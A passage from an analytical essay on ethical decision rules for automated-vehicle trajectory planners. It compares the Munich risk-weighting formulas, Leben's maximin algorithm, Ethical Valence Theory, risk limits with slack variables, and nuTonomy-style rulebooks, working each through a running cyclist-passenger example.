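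The Munich formulas already include one kind of normalisation. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the Bayes and equality terms by the number of people or pairs to keep the balance between the principles from shifting when more road users are present. This division can itself shift the balance, because the maximin term is not an average. Adding ten pedestrians on a distant pavement, who face no risk whatever the vehicle does, shrinks the differences between trajectories on the other two terms but leaves the maximin term unchanged. With all weights at 1 and γ at 10, the weighted sum is now 0.0245 for CROSS and 0.0206 for VERGE, so the vehicle leaves the road instead of crossing into the oncoming lane. Five such pedestrians would be enough to change the decision.

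### Hard cases for each principle

Without the other two terms, the Bayes principle would make a planner give one person a risk of 0.50 rather than give ten people 0.051 each, because 0.50 is slightly less than the total of 0.51. The equality principle is meant to prevent such results, but it can favour an option that is worse for some people and better for nobody. If one option gives three people risks of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and another gives all three 0.03, the equality principle favours the second. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the levelling-down objection: if equality is valuable in itself, making some people worse off and no one better off is an improvement in at least one respect.

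Egalitarians usually reply that equality is one value among several, and that concern for people's welfare outweighs it in such cases. A weighted sum has the same structure, so this reply can be tested on the Munich formulas. If the safest person's risk rises by a small amount d and everyone else's stays the same, the average risk rises by d/n. The safest person is now closer to each of the n − 1 others, which lowers the average difference by 2d/n. With equal weights, the sum of the two terms therefore falls by d/n, so the planner scores the change as an improvement even though it makes one person less safe and no one safer.

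In the running example, a version of BRAKE could raise the oncoming driver's risk from 0 to 0.01 and help nobody, and the planner would still choose it over the original. The Bayes term would rise from 0.0167 to 0.0200, but the equality term would fall from 0.0267 to 0.0200. The maximin term wouldn't change as long as the driver's possible harm stayed below the cyclist's 0.80, so the total cost would drop by 0.0033.

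To rule this out, the Bayes weight has to be at least twice the equality weight, regardless of the number of people. Both published settings with equal weights fail this condition. It is hard to guess how often this affected a decision in the simulations, because a planner can only make the mistake when two candidates differ in this way, and even then the comfort and progress costs may determine which one it picks.

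Maximin can rank an option as better even though it is likely to injure more people. Suppose one option gives a single cyclist a 1 per cent chance of a crash with a harm of 0.61, while another gives each of ten pedestrians a 50 per cent chance of a crash with a harm of 0.60. The second option scores better on the Munich maximin term because 0.60 is less than 0.61. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.006 under the first option and 3 under the second.

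Very unlikely crashes cause a different problem. Suppose the vehicle on the VERGE trajectory has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a tree, with a harm of 0.95 to the passenger. This hardly changes anyone's chance of injury, but it raises the greatest harm from 0.40 to 0.95. With all weights at 1 and γ at 1, VERGE's cost rises from 0.483 to 1.033, and the planner chooses CROSS instead. The forecasts add to the problem because a normal distribution gives every position some probability above zero. A working planner therefore needs a cutoff below which it ignores a collision as too unlikely, but a crash just above the cutoff still counts in full. Geisslinger and colleagues use maximin only in combination with the other principles, which softens these results by an amount that depends on the weights and γ.

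### Leben's algorithm

Some philosophers have defended maximin as the only term in a collision rule. The American philosopher Derek Leben did so in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), as an alternative to utilitarian proposals for crashes that will harm either pedestrians or passengers.

Leben's algorithm starts from the vehicle's estimate of each person's survival probability under each possible action. It then works out which action a self-interested person would agree to in Rawls's original position, an imaginary bargaining situation in which nobody knows which of the affected people they will be. Leben adopts Rawls's assumption that people in this position would use maximin. The vehicle therefore finds the lowest survival probability under each action and takes the action for which this figure is highest.

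Leben wants a procedure that always produces a single answer, so it needs a way to break ties. The usual extension of maximin, leximin, compares the second-worst-off people when the worst-off are equal, then the third-worst-off, and so on.

The running example has no survival probabilities, but each person's chance of avoiding serious injury (1 minus their risk) can be used instead.

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Lowest |
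|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAKE | 0.990 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| CROSS | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| VERGE | 0.920 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.920 |

Leben's rule picks CROSS, whereas the Munich maximin term on its own picks VERGE. Both appeal to Rawls and are called maximin, but they identify the worst-off person differently. For Leben, it is the person with the lowest chance of surviving, so the one-in-a-million tree makes almost no difference. In the Munich term, it is the person who would be hurt most if a crash happened, however unlikely the crash. Leben's version seems closer to what people mean by "worst-off", since a passenger with a remote chance of a terrible injury is not badly off.

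*Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Keeling, 2018) rejects Leben's proposal. Its citations include Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* and Derek Parfit's *Justifiability to each person*, both part of a long debate about whether many smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one. The standard objection to maximin is that it gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off. Suppose one action leaves one person with a 94.0 per cent chance of survival and nine others in no danger, while another leaves all ten with a 94.1 per cent chance. Leben's rule requires the second action, which improves one person's chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points but raises the expected number of deaths from 0.06 to 0.59.

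A defender could treat small differences in the lowest figure as ties. That would resolve this example, but someone would have to set the threshold, and the same problem would return for differences just above it.

The step from the original position to maximin is also open to doubt. Rawls thought maximin reasonable in special conditions, where people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face alternatives that include outcomes they could not accept. Leben's algorithm, however, starts with estimated probabilities, and the minimum it guarantees may be a high chance of death. The economist John Harsanyi argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the option with the best average outcome. In the running example, such a person faces a 1.7 per cent chance of serious injury under BRAKE and 3 per cent under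 either alternative, so from the same starting point they would choose BRAKE.

In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben defends maximin on a broader basis. He argues that moral theories are attempts to find the best solution to a problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that Rawls's contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those people would agree to under fair conditions, leads to maximin. This argument gives engineers a reason to look for rules that nobody would have grounds to reject, instead of copying people's moral reactions. But it doesn't clearly favour maximin, because if everyone took each role in traffic equally often, a rule that minimised average risk would lower each person's lifetime risk, and self-interested people should welcome it.

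People don't take every role in traffic equally often. Someone who cycles every day and never rides in an automated vehicle will be the least protected person in most of their encounters with one. Lower average risk may mean little to them if passengers get most of the benefit, so they have a reason to ask for more than the Bayes principle offers. This supports giving extra weight to people who are regularly among the least protected, which is a weaker demand than maximin's absolute priority for whoever is worst off in a particular emergency.

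## Whose risk counts for more: passengers, vulnerable road users and those at fault

The Bayes, equality and maximin principles give cyclists no extra protection for being cyclists. All three formulas are anonymous, so if a cyclist and a passenger exchanged their risks and harms, every term would keep its value. A higher maximin weight often helps the cyclist, but only because the cyclist is often the person who would be hurt worst. To favour cyclists as such, a planner must multiply each cyclist's risk by a personal weight before combining it with anyone else's.

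### What a weight on a person does

Suppose the planner in the running example multiplies the cyclist's risk by w, then adds up the three risks. The total is 0.010 + 0.040w for BRAKE, 0.060 + 0.030w for CROSS and 0.080 + 0.010w for VERGE.

| Cyclist's weight (w) | BRAKE | CROSS | VERGE | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.075 | 0.085 | BRAKE |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.090 | BRAKE |
| 2 | 0.090 | 0.120 | 0.100 | BRAKE |
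| 3 | 0.130 | 0.150 | 0.110 | VERGE |

The planner switches from BRAKE to VERGE when w passes 7/3, or about 2.33, and never chooses CROSS. At that threshold, the 0.030 that VERGE takes off the cyclist's risk counts for as much as the 0.070 it adds to the passenger's.

Because risk here is the probability of serious injury, setting w to 3 means that the planner counts one seriously injured cyclist as equal to three seriously injured passengers. In a hundred such emergencies, BRAKE would seriously injure about four cyclists and one passenger, and VERGE about one cyclist and eight passengers. With this weight the planner chooses VERGE, which protects cyclists but causes almost twice as many serious injuries in total.

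Vulnerability alone doesn't justify giving extra weight to the cyclist's harm, because the harm values already include it. The cyclist's harm under BRAKE is 0.80 and the passenger's is 0.20, largely because the cyclist has no vehicle body around them. There would have to be another reason for the extra weight, for example that cyclists put few other people in danger, or that they get nothing from the passenger's journey.

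An expert group advising the European Commission recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles should help redress inequalities in vulnerability among road users. Geisslinger thinks the equality term meets this recommendation when combined with a harm model that treats vulnerable road users separately. In the running example, however, CROSS ranks first under the equality principle, and it lowers the cyclist's risk only from 0.040 to 0.030 while raising the other two people's risks to the same level. VERGE protects the cyclist far better but ranks last under that principle.

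### Claims, valences and moral profiles

A planner can also rank people without specifying how much more one counts than another. Evans and colleagues do this in their Ethical Valence Theory. Every road user has a claim on the vehicle not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger the worse the threatened injury. Each claim is a pro tanto reason, meaning that it counts for or against an act but can be outweighed. Every road user also has a valence, a rank based on their category. A moral profile then sets how claims and valences together determine what the vehicle does.

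The designers choose the categories. Evans and colleagues give an example based on age and type of road user, drawing on studies of public preferences. Young pedestrians come first, followed by old pedestrians, young people in vehicles, old people in vehicles, other adult pedestrians and finally other adults in vehicles. A 40-year-old on foot therefore ranks below a 70-year-old in a car, although the pedestrian has no protection. The theory would work equally well with a different order.

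In the theory, an objection has to come from a single person, so many small claims can't combine to defeat a large one. Evans and colleagues take this restriction from contractualism, the view, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Numbers still matter when groups are ranked, since the group with the greater number of highly ranked members has priority. A car carrying one young and one old person outranks a car carrying one young person and two other adults, even though the second car has more people.

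The vehicle uses this procedure only in a dilemma, when every available action would break at least one of its three duties: to keep its passengers out of danger, to keep other road users out of danger, and to obey traffic law. Otherwise, the ordinary planner stays in control. In a dilemma, the moral profile takes over, and avoiding harm to people has priority over traffic law.

Evans and colleagues describe two profiles for a vehicle. With the risk-averse altruist profile, the vehicle considers only actions that keep the impact below the limit for a severe crash, and takes the one with the lowest expected harm to the highest-ranked person outside the vehicle. If actions tie, it takes the one with the lowest expected harm to the passengers. If no action is below the limit, it minimises the expected harm to the passengers. With the threshold egoist profile, the vehicle protects the passengers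 until the risk to someone of higher rank becomes severe, and then protects that person.

In the dilemma of the oncoming car, the pedestrian and the wall, the young pedestrian ranks first, the oncoming car second and the automated vehicle third. Even aiming for the wall leaves the pedestrian with some expected harm, because a manoeuvre can go wrong.

| Speed | Vehicle aims for | Expected harm to passengers | Expected harm to pedestrian | Chosen by |
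|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s | Oncoming car | 7.02 | 1.57 | |
| 15 m/s | Pedestrian | 2.46 | 12.57 | Altruist |
| 15 m/s | Wall | 12.64 | 1.57 | Egoist |
| 7.5 m/s | Oncoming car | 4.08 | 0.56 | |
| 7.5 m/s | Pedestrian | 1.12 | 4.51 | Egoist |
| 7.5 m/s | Wall | 4.86 | 0.56 | Altruist |

At the higher speed, the altruistic vehicle runs over a young pedestrian to save its passengers, and the egoistic one drives its passengers into a wall. Each profile puts one side first only while the danger to the other side is moderate, and the preference reverses in the worst crashes. A passenger who mainly feared being killed would therefore be safer in the altruistic vehicle. The names describe how the profiles treat lesser injuries, so a buyer who relied on the names could easily choose the wrong profile.

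The same reversal appears in the running example if the ranking is cyclist, oncoming driver, passenger. The 10 per cent limit for a severe crash corresponds to a harm of 0.10, and every possible crash in the example exceeds it. The altruist therefore picks BRAKE, which is best for the passenger, and the egoist picks VERGE, which is best for the cyclist. If the limit were 0.45, both would pick VERGE. The altruist would do so because BRAKE and VERGE both keep the passenger below the limit and VERGE is better for the cyclist. The egoist would do so because only VERGE keeps the cyclist below the limit.

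An ordinal ranking avoids the awkward statement that one cyclist equals three passengers. But the altruist profile still trades harm to some people against harm to others, and the terms are harder to see. It allows any increase in the passengers' harm, up to the limit, for even the smallest gain to the person ranked first.

### The responsibility term

The Munich planner can also treat people differently according to their part in creating the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues subtract a fourth term, w_B × J_R, from their risk cost, with the same weight as the Bayes term:

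J_R(u) = r₁(u) × R₁(u) + … + r_n(u) × R_n(u)

Here r is a person's responsibility for the risk and is at least 0 but less than 1. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude 1 because the planner would then ignore that person's risk.

Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for responsibility, one of which is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates a reachable set for each road user, which is the area that person could get to by a given moment within the limits of physics and traffic law. If a possible collision with a cyclist lies inside the cyclist's set, the cyclist isn't responsible for it. If it lies outside, the collision is either physically impossible or would require the cyclist to break a rule. Geisslinger and colleagues think the responsibility value, r, should be lower for failing to signal than for running a red light, but they leave the exact values to later research.

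Another ground is the danger a vehicle creates through its mass and speed. Motorised road users get a small r however well they drive. Geisslinger and colleagues compare this to strict liability, the legal doctrine that a person can owe compensation for damage even if they weren't careless. The remaining ground is whether a road user could have acted to avoid the collision. In a rear-end collision, the driver behind is responsible because they could normally have kept a longer gap.

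The formula in the 2022 preprint has an error in scale. J_B is an average over n people, but J_R is a sum. Together, the two terms multiply a person's risk by w_B × (1/n − r). This factor is negative whenever r is greater than 1/n, so the cost falls as the person's risk rises.

With three people, raising only one person's risk lowers the sum of the two terms if that person's r is above 1/3. Suppose the cyclist in the running example has an r of 0.5 and w_B is 1. For BRAKE, the two terms add up to 0.0167 − 0.0200 = −0.0033. A version of BRAKE that raised the cyclist's risk from 0.040 to 0.050 and changed nothing else would give 0.0200 − 0.0250 = −0.0050, so it would rank better on these terms. Yet Geisslinger and colleagues chose w_B as the weight for J_R to ensure that the planner never tries to raise a responsible person's risk without any benefit.

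The equality term can hide the error. If the responsible person already has the highest risk, raising it widens the gap to everyone else. With equal weights, this wider gap adds 2/n to the factor, so the factor becomes negative only when r exceeds 3/n. That is impossible with three people, but with ten people it happens once r is just above 0.3.

In his later dissertation, Geisslinger warns that subtracting responsibility carries this danger, and he divides the responsibility term by n. The factor becomes w_B × (1 − r)/n, which is always positive, so the responsibility term now weights each person by 1 − r. A cyclist with an r of 0.5 counts half, as in the top row of the table of weights, and the planner chooses BRAKE by a wider margin. The small r for motorised road users shifts the result towards VERGE. But if the cyclist had no responsibility and only the Bayes and responsibility terms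 counted, the passenger's r would have to exceed 4/7 before the planner switched to VERGE.

Even the corrected term can reward extra risk, because r depends on the trajectory. Suppose on one trajectory the cyclist has a risk of 0.020, and the possible collision lies inside their reachable set, so r is 0. On another, the risk is 0.030, but the collision point lies outside the set and r is 0.5. The planner counts 0.020 for the first and 0.015 for the second, so these terms favour the more dangerous trajectory, on which the cyclist would be to blame. Geisslinger cites evidence that planners based only on responsibility may put avoiding blame ahead of preventing accidents. Fixing a single value of r for each person before the planner compares trajectories would remove this problem.

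The discount also makes levelling down more likely. If the safest person has an r of 0.5, the Bayes weight must be at least four times the equality weight, rather than twice, to prevent it. The effect on driving is unknown because Geisslinger and colleagues left the term out of their simulations. The other road users in those simulations followed fixed behaviour and did not react to the automated vehicle.

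### Should fault reduce a person's protection?

The first argument for discounting the risk to people at fault is fairness. If a driver runs a red light and the vehicle must endanger either that driver or a pedestrian crossing on green, few people would accept a random choice between them. Traffic rules let people rely on each other, and someone who follows them has reason to complain if the planner makes them bear the risk of another person's violation.

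Geisslinger and colleagues also hope the discount will discourage abuse by pedestrians, who might step out in front of automated vehicles because they know the vehicles will stop. But the discount matters only when the planner has to trade one person's risk against another's or against some other aim, and a pedestrian who steps out expects the vehicle to stop easily. If the prospect of being hit doesn't deter someone, a term in a cost function probably won't either, especially if they have never heard of it.

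The main practical objection is that breaking a rule is weak evidence of blame. Geisslinger and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen in which one pedestrian runs into the road out of carelessness and another because somebody is chasing them. Both leave their reachable sets in the same way. The cyclist in the running example may have swerved to avoid an opening car door, and a child who runs after a ball may not be blameworthy at all.

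A high r could also be disproportionate, because a small traffic offence usually leads to a fine, whereas a high r could give the offender a much greater chance of serious injury. Geisslinger acknowledges that people may see the term as punishment and suggests describing it as a responsibility to avoid the collision. This description suits a driver who has to give way and still has time to brake, but a good forecast already includes the likely braking, so adding a discount counts it twice. The description is much less suitable for a cyclist who has already swerved, since there may be nothing more they can do.

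Kauppinen argues in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?* that people become liable to bear a risk by voluntarily doing something that foreseeably creates it when they had reasonable alternatives. Choosing to ride in an automated vehicle can meet this condition, so he thinks the vehicle should, other things being equal, shift risk from bystanders to its users. On this view, the passenger's risk might count for less even if the vehicle breaks no rule.

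The easiest version to defend is a low r for serious violations that the vehicle can identify with confidence, such as running a red light. It would change the vehicle's choice only in close cases, and a person wrongly blamed would lose little protection.

### Putting passengers first

Some people hold that a vehicle should instead favour its passengers. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, describes a case that tests this view. An automated vehicle is waiting at a pedestrian crossing when a distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 miles per hour. The vehicle can move into the next lane to avoid the impact, but the driver may then hit a pedestrian on the crossing. If it stays, the driver hits it, but the crash harms its passenger far less than it would harm a pedestrian.

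A planner that minimised total harm would keep the vehicle where it was, even if staying would paralyse the passenger and moving would kill the pedestrian. Goodall thinks most people would find that unacceptable. The passenger's vehicle is not at fault, so the passenger may feel entitled to get out of the way. American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, with exceptions such as a parent's duty to a child or the duty of someone who caused the danger. A moral duty to accept some risk for others is plausible, but nobody has established how much risk a passenger should have to bear, so there is no established number to put in a planner.

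Evans and colleagues defend a limited partiality toward passengers. Passengers may see the vehicle as acting on their behalf, and may expect it to give their safety and their family's the weight they would give it themselves. Being a passenger is then one morally relevant fact among several, so the vehicle can still give weight to everyone else's safety. Strict impartiality could also lead to more deaths if automated driving prevents many crashes but people refuse to buy vehicles that might sacrifice them. Gerdes and Thornton similarly expect that society might admire a self-sacrificing car but its owners would not.

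But the people outside the vehicle did not buy it and have no say in its settings. A parent who grabs their own child first acts on a relationship, whereas a manufacturer that gives passengers a weight of 3 sets one policy for every pedestrian its vehicles meet. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held in its 2017 rules that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice people who do not. Goodall also warns that buyers' wishes give manufacturers a reason to hide excessive self-protection in complex software, where only testing by government or industry might reveal it.

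The arguments for partiality are more convincing when the vehicle declines to take on someone else's danger than when it shifts its own danger onto someone else. In Goodall's case, if the vehicle moves aside, the pedestrian still faces a threat that the distracted driver created. Steering into a cyclist to spare the passenger a collision with a lorry would create a new threat to somebody who was safe. Weighting the passenger's risk treats both cases alike, because it counts the resulting risks regardless of their source.

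### Personal traits and the helmet case

Official rules are much stricter about age, sex and health. Evans and colleagues quote the German commission as forbidding any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution. Evans and colleagues' own illustrative ranking uses age, so it would break this rule. They suggest that categories based on vulnerability in traffic, such as cyclist and pedestrian, might satisfy it. Geisslinger and colleagues leave age, gender and quality of life out of their harm model, in line with ethics committees' requirements and the basic legal position in many countries. Goodall adds that an engineer who valued older pedestrians less because survey respondents did so would violate the ban on age discrimination in the ethics code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

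Evans and colleagues point out that age could enter a planner in two ways. It could affect a person's valence, making one life count for more than another, or it could affect the claim, because the same impact is more likely to seriously injure or kill an older person. The ban on using age is easy to defend in the first case, since weighting lives by age denies people equal standing. The second use would give older people more protection, and a planner that leaves it out will underestimate the harm to them. Ignoring age is still a reasonable choice, because the vehicle would often misjudge it and the same data would make the first use possible, but that choice leaves older pedestrians less protected.

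A helmet raises a similar problem, although it is not a personal trait in this sense. Goodall devised a case in which a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A planner that minimises harm hits the one with the helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive.

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects a rider's incentives. The harm is 0.40 with a helmet and 0.70 without, and the vehicle chooses at random when both riders wear helmets or neither does. Each cell gives one rider's risk in such an emergency.

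| | Other rider has no helmet | Other rider has a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| No helmet | 0.35 | 0 |
| Helmet | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Whatever the other rider does, this rider is safer without a helmet. But if both go without, each has a risk of 0.35, compared with 0.20 if both wore helmets. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The real incentive would be weak, because such emergencies are rare and a helmet helps in every other crash. However weak the incentive, it is unfair that the careful rider takes the whole impact because they were careful.

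Evans and colleagues object to reversing the rule, because a vehicle that deliberately hit the rider without a helmet would seem to punish people for breaking the law. They suggest that it might be wise to ignore helmets in the decision, even though a helmet clearly affects the strength of a rider's claim to safety. With the invented numbers, choosing at random between a rider with a helmet and one without gives an expected harm of 0.55, compared with 0.40 for always hitting the rider with the helmet. Avoiding a penalty for riders who take care therefore adds 0.15 to the expected harm. Gerdes and Thornton doubt that sensors could support such fine distinctions, since object recognition is imperfect and may miss details such as a person's posture.

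They extend the argument to cars, saying that a vehicle that chose to hit the most crashworthy car would cancel the benefit that car's owner had paid for. The Munich formulas ignore helmets but include mass, which can instead favour the better-protected person. In the earlier head-on example, hitting the 3,000-kilogram van gives its driver a harm of 0.20 and the passenger 0.80, while hitting the 1,500-kilogram car gives both people 0.50. The total harm is the same, so the Bayes principle ranks the two options equally if the collision probabilities are equal. Maximin favours hitting the lighter car, because its highest harm is 0.50 rather than 0.80. The van's extra mass therefore reduces its driver's harm in a collision and also leads the planner to hit the other car.

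## Principles as limits and ranked rules

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for one person can make up for a loss to another, whatever the weights. Engineers who want to prevent some of these trade-offs can set a limit that a trajectory must not exceed. They can also rank the rules, so that a lower rule matters only when options tie on every higher one. Both methods look more like duties than a sum does, but engineers still have to specify what the planner does when it can't follow every rule.

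### When no trajectory keeps every rule

In a dilemma, no trajectory satisfies all the hard constraints. Gerdes and Thornton call such a planning problem infeasible. The solver then has no trajectory to select, even though a vehicle travelling at 12 metres per second still has to follow one.

The usual remedy is a slack variable, an extra quantity that measures how far a trajectory exceeds a limit. For a limit L on each person's risk, the planner solves:

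minimise J(u) + k × (s₁ + … + s_n), subject to R_i(u) ≤ L + s_i and s_i ≥ 0

J is the objective the planner ordinarily minimizes, evaluated for trajectory u. R_i is the risk to person i, s_i is the slack for that person, and k is the penalty weight on slack. If a trajectory keeps everyone within the limit, every s_i is zero and so is the penalty term. If no trajectory does, the planner looks for the one that minimizes the sum of J and the penalty for exceeding the limit.

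Suppose L is 0.025 in the running example. BRAKE exceeds the limit by 0.015 for the cyclist. CROSS exceeds it by 0.005 for each of three people, which also adds up to 0.015, and VERGE exceeds it by 0.055 for the passenger. BRAKE and CROSS therefore tie, and the ordinary cost decides between them. If the engineers square each slack before adding, the totals are 0.000225 for BRAKE and 0.000075 for CROSS, so CROSS wins when k is high. The shape of the penalty therefore determines whether one large breach counts as worse than three small ones, which is a moral question.

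Gerdes and Thornton accept that this makes the planner a hybrid. It follows rules until it reaches a dilemma, then chooses using the weights on the broken rules, as a consequentialist would. Thornton, Pan, Erlien and Gerdes developed the approach in *Incorporating Ethical Considerations into Automated Vehicle Control* (2017). They used model predictive control, in which a solver re-optimises the trajectory in every planning cycle.

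Gerdes and Thornton propose three collision rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The vehicle should not hit a pedestrian or cyclist. It should not hit another vehicle, unless avoiding the collision would break the first rule. It should not hit any other object, unless avoiding the collision would break either of the first two rules. They would enforce this order by giving the slack variables different penalty weights.

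These rules require the vehicle to recognise types of object but not to estimate injuries. In the running example, every trajectory has a 5 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, so all three tie on the first rule. CROSS loses on the second because it risks hitting the oncoming car, and VERGE loses on the third because it risks hitting something beside the road. The vehicle therefore brakes, although braking is the worst option for the cyclist, whom the first rule is meant to protect. Gerdes and Thornton expect some poor outcomes and think society might accept them in return for clear rules, since unavoidable collisions should be rare.

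### A limit on each person's risk

Geisslinger and colleagues limit risk rather than collisions. They point out that governments already do this indirectly, because a speed limit or a rule on following distance accepts some risk to keep traffic flowing. Their planner treats any trajectory above the maximum acceptable risk as invalid, and the vehicle can take one only if no valid trajectory remains. For example, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, the vehicle stays behind them, however much time it loses.

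The planner applies the limit to each collision separately for most road users, but for the automated vehicle it combines the risks from separate collisions. If the vehicle's passenger faces a risk of 0.03 from a lorry and another 0.03 from a car, and the two are independent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.97, or about 0.059. The trajectory then fails a limit of 0.05, although each risk alone is below it.

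The table shows the running example under four settings. The Bayes, equality and maximin weights are all 1, γ is 1, and comfort and progress are the same for every trajectory.

| Limit on each person's risk | Trajectories within the limit | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | BRAKE, CROSS, VERGE | VERGE |
| 0.05 | BRAKE, CROSS | CROSS |
| 0.035 | CROSS | CROSS |
| 0.025 | None | VERGE |

A limit of 0.05 protects the passenger by ruling out VERGE, which would expose them to a risk of 0.080. A limit of 0.035 also rules out BRAKE, because the cyclist's risk would be 0.040. Tightening the limit to 0.025 leaves no valid trajectory, so the planner falls back on the risk cost alone, which ignores how far each trajectory exceeds the limit. The planner then chooses VERGE again, so the stricter limit raises the risk to the passenger, the person most at risk, from 0.030 to 0.080.

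The planner's validity levels could prevent this if one of the lower levels had a looser limit. After finding nothing below 0.025, the planner would try 0.035 and choose CROSS. With many closely spaced limits, it would always choose the trajectory whose highest individual risk is lowest, which is Leben's version of maximin. Engineers who add enough fallback levels to a limit therefore adopt a distributive principle, even if they don't intend to.

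### Ranking people and ranking rules

A lexical ordering avoids the need to assign a numerical penalty to each broken rule. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) combined it with model predictive control in *Ethical Decision-Making Platform in Autonomous Vehicles with Lexicographic Optimization Based Model Predictive Controller*. As Li and Okhrin describe the method, it ranks road users and first finds the lowest collision risk it can achieve for the highest-ranked one. It then holds that value fixed while it minimises the risk to the next, and continues down the list. *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, applies the same kind of optimisation to obstacles ranked by how serious it would be to hit them.

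In the running example, a planner that ranks the cyclist first chooses VERGE, and one that ranks the passenger first chooses BRAKE. If the oncoming driver is ranked first, BRAKE and VERGE tie at zero, and the choice depends on who is ranked next. The planner never chooses CROSS, because it isn't the best option for anyone.

The planner is very sensitive to small differences in risk to the person ranked first. Suppose the ranking is driver, passenger, cyclist, and the vehicle chooses BRAKE because the driver's risk is tied and braking is safer for the passenger. If BRAKE also carried a one-in-a-million risk for the driver, that tie would disappear and the vehicle would choose VERGE, which increases the passenger's risk from 0.010 to 0.080. Engineers can treat small differences as ties, but then the results may not form a consistent order. With a tolerance of 0.001, risks of 0.0100 and 0.0108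 tie, as do 0.0108 and 0.0116, but 0.0100 is preferred to 0.0116.

Ranking rules instead of people reduces this problem, because most trajectories comply with most rules and so tie at zero. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents the system that the self-driving company nuTonomy used to rank rules. A rule is a function that scores how badly each possible outcome breaks it, with zero for full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs unranked.

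Censi and colleagues assign every outcome a degree of violation on each rule instead of ruling any out as infeasible, so the vehicle can compare outcomes even when all of them are catastrophic. The comparison depends on how each rule measures violation. A speed rule that gives 0 below the limit and 1 above it provides no reason to slow down once the vehicle is speeding, so Censi and colleagues prefer to measure how long it speeds, or how long and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the body.

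Option x is at least as good as option y if every rule that x breaks more badly than y does is outranked by a rule that x breaks less badly. Three invented rules illustrate this in the emergency from the running example. Two measure the amount by which a person's risk exceeds 0.035, and the third measures the risk to anyone who was safe before the vehicle acted.

| Rule | BRAKE | CROSS | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
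| Cyclist's risk above 0.035 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger's risk above 0.035 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 |
| New danger to someone who was safe | 0 | 0.030 | 0 |

Each trajectory breaks exactly one rule, so the vehicle takes the trajectory that breaks the lowest-ranked rule. It brakes if the cyclist's rule ranks lowest, takes VERGE if the passenger's rule does, and crosses into the oncoming lane if the rule against new danger does. The size of each violation makes no difference. When the passenger's rule ranks lowest, the vehicle takes VERGE even though the passenger's excess is nine times the cyclist's.

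If a regulator puts the rule against new danger at the top and leaves the other two unranked, BRAKE and VERGE both rank above CROSS, but neither ranks above the other. Censi and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because a public authority can set the important priorities and leave the details to manufacturers. They also say that engineers should not choose the main priorities on safety and liability themselves. In this case, though, the manufacturer would be deciding whether to protect the cyclist or the passenger.

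*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) both treat the weighted sum as the special case in which all rules have equal rank. In the system of Censi and colleagues, however, giving two rules equal rank settles a comparison only when one option is at least as good as the other on both rules. Before the planner can trade one rule against the other, someone has to choose weights to combine them. A rulebook therefore removes the need for weights only between rules of different rank.

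The order of the rules also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for such rulebooks, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may rank progress above staying on the correct side of the road. Censi and colleagues expect people to disagree about nearly every priority except putting human safety first. Their production software had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering the road rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

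### What a ranking did in an unavoidable crash

Censi and colleagues tested the effect of priority on nuTonomy's research platform by giving the planner false information that two vehicles had suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead. One was in the automated vehicle's lane, moving against traffic, and the other was in the opposite lane. Both approached at 1 metre per second. The automated vehicle was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could slow by at most 3.5 metres per second each second, so it couldn't stop in time.

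When the rulebook treated all collisions alike and measured them by expected impact speed, the vehicle swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the vehicle's own fault above those caused by others, the vehicle stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, so it was not at fault but the impact speed was higher. A manufacturer may have good legal reasons for that ranking, but the people in the two vehicles might reasonably prefer the slower crash.

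The same method also affects ordinary driving, as in another test where a stationary vehicle partly blocked the way. The planner crossed the lane boundary to leave more room when clearance ranked above lane keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed closer when the order was reversed. In *Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints*, Halder, Christ and Althoff also start from a rulebook and look for the smallest violation when a vehicle can't satisfy every rule, but they use reachable sets to prevent collisions.

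### When large weights can imitate a ranking

Solving one problem after another takes time, so engineers often replace the ranking with a weighted sum whose weights are very different. With a fixed list of options, the weighted sum can make exactly the same choice as the ranking. In the table of three rules, the vehicle chooses VERGE if the passenger's rule has a weight of 1, the cyclist's rule has a weight above 9, and the rule against new danger has a weight above 1.5.

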